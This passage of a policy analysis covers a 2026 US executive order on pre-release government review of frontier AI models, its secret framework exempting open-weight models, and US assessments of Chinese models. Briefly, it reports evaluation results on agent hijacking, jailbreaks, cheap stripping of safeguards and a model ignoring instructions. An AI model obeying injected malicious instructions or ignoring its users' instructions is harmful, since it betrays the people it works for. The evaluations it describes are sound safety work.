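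The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noted that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for publishing the results. The US and British institutes still published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024.

The administration moved towards a more formal review after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. Some officials talked publicly about an "FDA for AI". Accounts conflict about the first draft order, which the White House scrapped in May. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes 90 days of mandatory testing, while Tech Policy Press's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* describes a voluntary review that already ruled out licensing.

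President Trump signed the final version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. The text is public, as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a review in three steps:

1. The government tests how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks, using classified benchmarks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
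2. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners rather than the public, so most customers may wait longer. If a developer gave the government the full 30 days and then ran a 13-day preview, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, the public would get the model 43 days after the government did. The developer could use some of that time for its own tests, so the review might delay the release by less.

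The order contains no penalty for declining and no standard that a model must meet to be released. It states that nothing in the section on model reviews authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer whose review was delayed couldn't use the order to demand a decision.

CAISI has only a minor role. The order assigns the framework to the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and all three consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that CAISI should lead the evaluations instead.

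### What is known about the framework

The order doesn't mention open-weight models. The exemption comes from the framework, which the public knows only through leaks. When the White House announced that the framework was finished, it would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

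On August 4, officials discussed the framework with leading AI companies. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal that the framework covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking and cybersecurity abilities (*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). Three people familiar with the policy also described the exemption for open models to POLITICO (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

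Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the framework apparently states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models after their release. Read literally, this protects only models that are already public. The other reports describe a broader exemption that also covers testing before release, but nobody outside the talks can check the wording.

| Feature | Source |
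|---|---|
| Government access up to 30 days before trusted partners | Text of the order |
| The NSA's director sets the threshold for covered models | Text of the order |
| No mandatory licensing | Text of the order |
| Covers only closed US models with leading cyber abilities | Unnamed sources, in Ramkumar's report |
| Exempts open-weight models | Unnamed sources, in the Journal and POLITICO |
| Does not restrict open models after release | Axios's account of the unpublished text |
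| What happens if testers find a serious problem | Not public |

Even the companies in the meeting may not know whether the framework covers them because, according to Ramkumar's sources, developers and the White House could interpret "state-of-the-art" differently. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would probably have to take part, while Meta and SpaceX, which also develop AI models, might not have to.

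### Why the government exempted open models

The White House has not explained the exemption. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two reasons. The first is that anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, so reviewing those safeguards would achieve little. But the review is about cyber abilities, which remain after the safeguards are removed. Testing before release also matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can recall published weights.

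The second reason is more convincing. The government wants American companies to publish more models that can compete with China's cheap and increasingly capable ones. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in an interview that the administration was "extremely interested in looking at ways to build US open source". A review that delayed these models would work against that goal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition.

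The exemption may also have seemed fairly safe in August, because open models were less capable than the best closed ones. If that gap closes, a fixed exemption for open weights would cover models with the same hacking abilities that led the government to start reviewing closed ones.

### Whether the review is a license

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, makes the fullest argument that this is de facto licensing. It concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the government now sets the standards, helps decide who gets early access and influences when a model reaches the public. Ten days after an order that disclaimed licensing, the government used export controls to take Anthropic's models off the market. Any developer thinking of skipping the voluntary review knows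 that this could happen again.

The think tank has long opposed the Trump administration, but others have reached similar conclusions. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the export controls on Anthropic as "effectively creating a licensing regime". Industry executives told Ramkumar that bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if someone raised safety concerns afterwards. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules.

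The executives might fear that skipping the review would be more profitable than taking part, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose a new model would earn $10 million a day. A 19-day suspension, the length of Fable's, would cost $190 million in sales, while a full 30-day delay for review would cost $300 million. Skipping the review would then pay even if a suspension were certain to follow. If the review overlapped with the developer's own testing and delayed the release by only five days, it would cost $50 million. Taking part would then pay if it lowered the chance of a suspension by more than 26 percentage points.

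That is a large reduction, so lost sales during a short suspension probably don't explain why developers cooperate. They may fear a longer suspension, customers leaving for good, or retaliation elsewhere. The Defense Department had already been trying to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a separate dispute. Developers may also cooperate because they want the government's help finding dangerous abilities before criminals do.

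The main difference from an approval regime is that a developer can legally release a model without the government's agreement. This difference would matter if a company did so and faced no consequences. SpaceX or Meta could test this by releasing a model that officials thought should have been reviewed. Until then, "de facto licensing" fairly describes the framework for the three companies most likely to be covered, but not for the rest of the market.

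In Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a critic called the earlier system the worst version of licensing because it was arbitrary and acted after release. The August framework moves the review to before release, but its decisions are no easier to predict because the threshold is classified and the rest of the framework is secret.

### The testing center since August

CAISI has become less independent and less transparent. Soon after the June order, the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments of models (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). By October the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI.

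In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. The Associated Press reported in November that officials at the center had been told to answer informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress test results to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

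It needs the money. The Associated Press found that it had no permanent head and put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The think tank Third Way puts the budget at $15 million. Either amount is far less than the developers spend on training the models.

The Super Intelligence Force, a new group led by four senior officials, is now responsible for the wider policy. It adopted its charter on October 15 and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The group commissioned a report on AI risks and planned a system for developers to report hacks and jailbreaks, but did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

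The framework is still secret. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for it in September under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### What a completed review tells a buyer

One prediction is that the review will help closed developers because their models will carry an official mark while open models look unvetted. De Mooy, a policy consultant, notes that the government could encourage companies to take part by letting them advertise that their models had completed a 30-day security review. In the earlier example, passing the review lowered the estimated chance that a model had a serious flaw from 10% to 4.3%, while the estimate for an exempt model stayed at 10%.

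That example assumed buyers knew how good the review was. Suppose they instead think it equally likely that the review catches 90% of flawed models or only 20%. They would then estimate a 4.8% chance that a model that passes is flawed. If the review actually catches 90%, the true chance is 1.1%, so secrecy hides most of the difference between an excellent review and a mediocre one. The government could correct this by publishing how many models it has reviewed and how many failed, without revealing the tests.

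The example also assumed that reviewed and exempt models were equally risky before review, but the framework selects models for their unusually strong hacking abilities. Suppose 20% of covered models have a serious flaw in their safeguards, compared with 10% of exempt ones, and the review catches 60% of the flawed models. A covered model that passes then has a 9.1% chance of a serious flaw, only slightly below the 10% chance for an exempt model.

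Completing the review may not amount to passing it, because the order provides for access and testing but not for a verdict. A model could complete the review even if the testers found problems, as long as the government didn't act on them. If no model ever fails, buyers learn nothing about a model's flaws from knowing that it completed the review. Completion might even mainly advertise the model's power, because only the most capable models qualify.

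Mike Sexton of Third Way argues that vetting helps customers only if officials have judged a model safe based on evidence rather than the developer's relationship with the White House (*Check Before Launch*, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly warns against accepting AI's outputs on "institutional faith". The move of CAISI's staff towards the White House makes evidence-based vetting harder. In experiments, AI seals mainly reassured people who trusted the institution behind them.

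The two companies that went through the government's process in June presented it very differently. OpenAI's Sam Altman announced the GPT-5.6 preview as "bad news" and promised to make the model generally available as fast as possible, so customers heard about a delay rather than a safety advantage. Anthropic came closer to using a review in its marketing when it reported that CAISI's researchers had found Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong. It had an obvious reason to do so, because a suspension had raised doubts about those safeguards.

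A business that made the federal review a condition of purchase would have trouble enforcing the condition because it couldn't check the results. It would also exclude every open-weight model, including ones that the government had deliberately exempted, and might be left with only three suppliers: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If every enterprise buyer imposed the condition and the other suppliers' customers moved to those three in proportion to their size, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, would rise from about 2,800 to about 3,580, based on Menlo Ventures' 2025 market shares.

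### Speed and certainty for exempt developers

The opposite prediction is that the exemption helps open-weight developers, who can publish a model as soon as it is ready. Ramkumar reported that OpenAI had delayed its latest tools while officials completed the framework. If the best open model is 180 days behind the best closed one, a 43-day delay would remove almost a quarter of the closed developer's lead. That developer would then have less time to charge high prices before a cheaper substitute appears.

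Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that the framework could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy replied that a voluntary framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models. Both could be right. Chinese developers were unlikely to submit their models anyway, so exempting them changes little, but they benefit because the review slows their closed American rivals. American open-weight developers gain more from the exemption itself, since the government could have pressed them to take part.

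After the Fable order, the national security outlet War on the Rocks made a related argument, warning that every unpredictable pause in access to American models risks pushing companies and governments towards Chinese ones. The problem it describes is uncertainty more than delay, since a customer can plan for a release that always comes 30 days late, but not for one that might come in a week or be blocked.

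The exemption gives open-weight developers less certainty than it seems to, because they can't read it and the administration can change it without telling them. It also doesn't rule out an export-control order like the one against Anthropic, which the government issued outside the review framework. Even so, open-weight developers don't have to reserve weeks for testing or guess whether their models cross a secret threshold.

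No one has a good measurement yet of which effect is larger. Open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway jumped in August, when companies learned of the exemption, but the exemption didn't change what customers could buy that month. Its effect would show up later, in which models developers chose to publish and how quickly.

### Licensing and the protection of incumbents

A similar dispute arose in 2023, when Altman urged the Senate to create a licensing agency. Critics suspected that established companies wanted rules that would keep out competitors. They were describing regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control.

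The usual reply is that a high threshold would spare small developers. Altman's proposal covered only models above a certain level of capability. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) goes further and argues that the rules should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. A small company would then have no duties, however capable its model. The revenue thresholds in California and New York partly follow this approach.

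The August framework supports the reply in one respect. If Ramkumar's sources are right, the burden falls on three of the richest AI companies, while open-weight developers and most smaller developers avoid it, which is the opposite of what critics feared in 2023.

But the threshold depends on a model's abilities, not on its developer's size. A start-up that trained a small closed model to find software vulnerabilities might be covered, and it would have much more trouble than Google finding staff to deal with intelligence agencies. The Congressional Research Service expects companies that take part to face probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and safety tests. Most of this work is the same for a small company as for a large one.

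The framework's secrecy adds another disadvantage. More than two dozen organizations argued in a September 9 letter to the president that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and "entrench" those companies' models (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the talks.

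The argument that a secret review harms developers who don't have to take part in it is strongest for small closed developers, who can't tell whether their next model will be covered and may have to hire a lawyer for advice. Open-weight developers have less to lose, but they can't confirm how the framework defines "open". That definition matters to a company that publishes its weights under a restrictive license or keeps its best model closed. The largest companies can ask the officials who wrote the framework.

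De Mooy suggests borrowing a remedy from export controls on encryption, where the government published the key length that triggered the rules but kept its assessment methods secret. A public threshold for AI would let a developer predict whether its model would be reviewed before it paid for training. This prediction would be easiest with a threshold based on compute. A threshold based on hacking ability would match the risk more closely, but that ability is hard to know before the model exists.

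Large companies can also gain from a review they find burdensome, because they get to know the officials, learn what worries them and help choose the trusted partners. According to De Mooy, around 100 organizations had early access to restricted models by August, under unpublished criteria. A bank with early access can start work with a new model weeks before its rivals, so the review may also affect competition among the developers' customers.

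### Who asked for what in 2026

Simple self-interest doesn't fully explain what the large closed developers asked for. OpenAI objected to making the June process permanent, but it also urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, the Associated Press reported. Even after the Fable order, Anthropic wanted the government to have legal power to block unsafe models. Both companies could gain if a well-funded agency made predictable decisions. They would gain more if the agency also reviewed their open-weight competitors, which is the outcome people worried about regulatory capture should watch for.

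The exemption suits Nvidia, which publishes open-weight models and sells the chips to run them. Tech Brew guessed that the exemption had pleased Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, more than Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Nvidia also sells chips to closed developers, so it would probably do well with or without the exemption, but open models give it more potential customers.

The groups behind the September letter have fewer products to sell and often disagree about regulation. They include Public Citizen, which usually wants stricter rules for companies, and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which usually want fewer rules. Their agreement that the framework should be published shows how few people outside the government and the largest companies defend keeping it secret. They may still disagree about what the framework should contain.

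Sexton wants mandatory vetting of frontier models before release, with an annual budget of at least $100 million for CAISI. Developers couldn't release a model that failed. Sexton acknowledges that government agencies can be slow and that a president could abuse the power to block releases. The proposal applies to "any AI lab looking to release frontier models" in the United States, with no exception for open weights. Open-weight developers would lose their speed advantage but could earn the same mark as other developers.

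Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June and introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Both bills would have the government license private auditors to check developers' safety claims. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend or restrict the model.

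Developers would choose and pay these auditors, much as websites paid TRUSTe, so an auditor might attract more business by being lenient. A license that the government could revoke would discourage this if somebody checked the auditors' work. Sexton mainly objects that neither bill requires anyone to decide, before a model's release, whether to block it. An audit would still be more useful to buyers than the current review if the auditor published its findings.

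The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the decision. The same limits would apply to restrictions on open-weight models. De Mooy proposes a maximum length for each review, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific law to stop it. That rule would help small closed developers most, because they are least able to survive an open-ended delay.

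## US government warnings about Chinese open-weight models

The US government keeps its reviews of leading American models mostly secret, but it publishes its assessments of Chinese ones. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate China's most advanced models and release the results, and CAISI published at least six assessments between September 2025 and September 2026. Three came out after the administration had reportedly told it to stop publishing, so that instruction apparently didn't cover Chinese models. Most of the assessments were unfavorable, and Congress and the security agencies have added their own warnings, but American companies have kept adopting Chinese models.

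### The first assessments

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost all of them. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.

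CAISI then tested how easily an outsider could misuse the models. Agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that conflicted with the user's task. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

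Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI is part of Lutnick's department, which gives buyers a reason to suspect that the assessment was partly an advertisement for American companies, even if its measurements are accurate.

In December 2025, CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind the leading American ones. The table shows five of the eight benchmarks CAISI used.

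| Benchmark | Kimi K2 Thinking | gpt-oss (American, open-weight) | GPT-5 (American, closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cybersecurity) | 50.5% | 42.2% | 65.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 40.0% | 49.5% | 73.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 56.2% | 42.6% | 63.0% |
| GPQA (science) | 83.8% | 71.2% | 86.9% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 84.3% | 72.9% | 91.9% |

Kimi scored higher than gpt-oss on seven of the eight tests. For a company that wants to run a model on its own machines, gpt-oss is a more useful comparison than GPT-5, which can't be downloaded, and the assessment is closer to a recommendation than a warning. Kimi's censorship was also much heavier in Chinese, where its answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English.

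### A lead of a few months

Later assessments measured how far Chinese models were behind American ones. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. In July, CAISI (2026) found that Z.ai's new GLM-5.2 was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months before it.

The July assessment was the most favorable of the series. CAISI called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and found it potentially harder to hijack or jailbreak than the other Chinese open models it had tested. But GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks.

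A lag of six or eight months matters a lot to a government that wants to stay ahead of China, but less to a business that was satisfied with the best American model of the previous December and can now get similar performance for much less money.

Also in July, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports its score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks that measure how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker take over the target, while the most capable models achieved it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

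The testers also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven.

The testers described these results as preliminary. They could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. Kimi's lead of eight percentage points over GLM-5.2 on that benchmark amounts to about three of 41 tasks, so it could be partly luck, though Kimi also did better in the simulated network attack. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because nobody was defending it.

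The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a more capable American model.

### Hacking ability as quality and as danger

On September 17, in the last of the six assessments, CAISI called GLM-5.3, a Chinese model from Z.ai, the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. In their own simulated tests, simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked against Claude models with safeguards.

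Testers outside the two companies also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. UK AISI had estimated a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. These estimates use different methods, so they don't show whether the gap is still narrowing.

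DeepSeek's models looked bad in 2025 partly because they did poorly on cyber tasks, while GLM-5.3 looked bad in 2026 because it did well on them. Both judgments make sense, because a model that scores low on these tasks is less capable but also less dangerous. A buyer therefore can't treat the score as a simple measure of quality or risk. A company that checks its own software for flaws would want a model with a high score, but a company that answers customers' questions about deliveries doesn't much need one.

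A model's hacking ability usually poses the most risk to people other than its buyers. The House Homeland Security Committee describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A bank that refused to use DeepSeek would have been no safer from this attacker. Warnings about hacking therefore give individual companies little reason to switch models, although they do give governments a reason to act.

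CAISI's results on hijacking should matter more to buyers. In its 2025 simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' login details. A company that gives an agent access to its email could suffer that kind of harm directly. Irregular found in separate tests that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which is relevant to buyers for the same reason.

### How Z.ai responded

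Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai worked with vetted security partners during that time. This resembles the US framework's early access for trusted partners, although Z.ai chose the delay itself.

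The delay gave defenders a short head start but couldn't make the safeguards permanent. According to the House committees' report, someone could cut GLM-5.3's refusal rate from roughly 95% to 3–6% for an estimated $4,400.

### The security agencies' advisory

In a joint advisory on September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns against the best American models, likely with the Chinese government's awareness (Bot Mutiny, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*, 2026).

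This complaint concerns how the developers built their models, not whether the models are safe to use. A customer might even find it reassuring, because a model trained on the answers of leading American models is likely to give similar answers. But the advisory makes it more likely that the US government will restrict the developers or their products, which increases the withdrawal risk.

### What Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere use

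The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a 50-page report on November 20, 2026, after a seven-month investigation. They received briefings from three American companies and obtained documents from each, including records of the companies' own evaluations of the models.

Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap".

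DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that its staff had downloaded or tested models from at least six Chinese companies. It had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 each to run. One is embedded in a larger system and could take up to six months to replace, but DoorDash expected it could replace most of the others almost immediately.

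Anysphere, which makes the coding platform Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reported that Anysphere claimed Composer 2 performed about as well as top American models at a fraction of the cost. The public learned that the base model was Chinese only after an independent developer identified it.

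The committees accept that companies adopt Chinese models for good commercial reasons: low cost, easy customization and performance close to that of the best models. In the latest independent ranking they consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

### The committees' aims

The committees also had a policy goal. Their Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, want a national effort to build competitive American open-weight models. In the headline of its press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the House Select Committee on China accused China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. The Chinese government has an interest too. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, quoted experts who called the inquiry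 politically driven.

The committees describe the three companies as "illustrative, not exhaustive". All three had already attracted attention for using Chinese models. The first letter to Airbnb quoted the company's public praise of Qwen, and the letter to DoorDash cited a post by one of its founders. These examples show how a company can use a Chinese model, but they can't be used to estimate how many companies do. They also leave out companies that considered a Chinese model and rejected it, where the effect of a warning would be easiest to see.

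In the parts of the report that Bot Mutiny reviewed, the committees did not allege that any of the companies had broken the law. Their 12 recommendations include bans on Chinese-developed models in federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk parts of critical infrastructure. They also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

### Whether buyers acted on the warnings

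The available figures show no sign that buyers turned away from Chinese models. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model platform in the year before the House report. *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of token requests from the United States on OpenRouter went to open-weight models in August 2026, and that most of those models were Chinese. DeepSeek's share on Vercel's gateway jumped in May, the same month CAISI said DeepSeek's V4 Pro model was eight months behind.

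These figures could miss some of the growth. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so the use of models on private servers doesn't appear in the developers' sales. The committees warn that spending data could "drastically understate" this use.

Rising use doesn't prove that the warnings failed, because use might have risen faster without them. CAISI also chooses to test China's strongest new models, which customers are most likely to want. A simple comparison of models CAISI criticized with models it ignored could therefore make the criticism appear to increase use.

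A fairer test would compare American and foreign customers' use of the same Chinese model before and after a US government warning. If the warning mattered, growth in use should slow more in the United States. Federal contractors would be another useful group to study because they have the most to lose from a ban. Nobody seems to have published either comparison.

The committees have some reason to doubt that warnings are enough. In 2012, the House Intelligence Committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Some phone companies, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert quoted in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), expects companies to ignore security again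 if a product costs less upfront.

Companies may also have decided that the warnings don't apply to them. The committees say that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. CAISI's tests of political bias matter little to a company that summarizes support calls in English. Large companies can test the models on their own work and learn more about performance than they would from a general benchmark.

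Waiting can also be a sensible response to the risk of a ban. Suppose a Chinese model saves a company $500,000 a year, and replacing it in a hurry would cost $2 million. The company gains on average as long as the chance of a ban is below 25% a year. If it can switch models in a day at almost no cost, it has little reason to act before a ban. By this reasoning, warnings should mainly discourage companies from building Chinese models deep into their systems, as DoorDash did with one of its 25 families.

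Some customers can't respond to a warning because they don't know it applies to them. Until the developer's discovery, a business that chose Composer 2 from an American company had no obvious way to know it was using a Chinese model. The proposed bill of materials would help such customers, and might change buyers' behavior more than another critical assessment would.

### Origin and openness

The table separates the government's concerns about a model's origin from those about the publication of its weights.

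| Concern | Chinese developer's own service | Chinese weights on American servers | American open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' data may reach China | Yes | Much less likely | No |
| Answers may favor the Chinese government | Yes | Yes, unless someone retrains the model | No |
| The US government may ban it | Yes | Yes | Less likely |
| Users can remove the safeguards | Not easily | Yes | Yes |
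| Old copies keep working after a withdrawal | No | Yes | Yes |

A business can therefore avoid the most familiar worry about Chinese AI, the loss of data, by downloading the weights, but downloadable weights also make it easier for anyone to remove the safeguards. The committees also cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. Running the model on an American server would not fix that problem, and a company could easily miss it in ordinary testing.

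GLM-5.2 seemed more resistant to hijacking than DeepSeek's models, although all of them are Chinese and open-weight. Weak resistance therefore doesn't necessarily come from a model's origin or openness, and developers can evidently improve resistance through training.

Warnings about China could still make buyers wary of all open-weight models. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* criticizes policymakers for treating openness itself as a new kind of risk. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open models are not inherently less secure, and warns that rules against them would favor closed American developers. The security claim is right for a company running its own copy, but criminals can also run their own copies, and no developer can stop them.

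In Washington, the warnings seem to have helped American open-weight developers. The August review framework exempts them, and the House committees want the government to support them. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, also wants the government to make safer open models a national priority. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, reports in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it. In August, Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter arguing that open weights increase competition and give customers more control over their data.

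Business customers' views are harder to determine. In their first months, Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads as gpt-oss, so American buyers don't avoid open weights as such. But gpt-oss came out before CAISI's first warning about DeepSeek, so this comparison can't show whether the warnings later damaged gpt-oss's reputation. In the British experiment on AI labels, people trusted an unlabeled system less after seeing a labeled one, but nobody seems to have tested whether criticism of one open model reduces trust in another.

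The damage is most likely to spread to companies that adapt open-weight models. After the Composer 2 episode, a cautious buyer may ask every American or European start-up where its model came from. A start-up that trained its own model, or built on gpt-oss or a Mistral model, can easily reassure the buyer. One that built on Qwen may have to retrain and retest its product on a different base to keep the customer, even if Qwen worked better.
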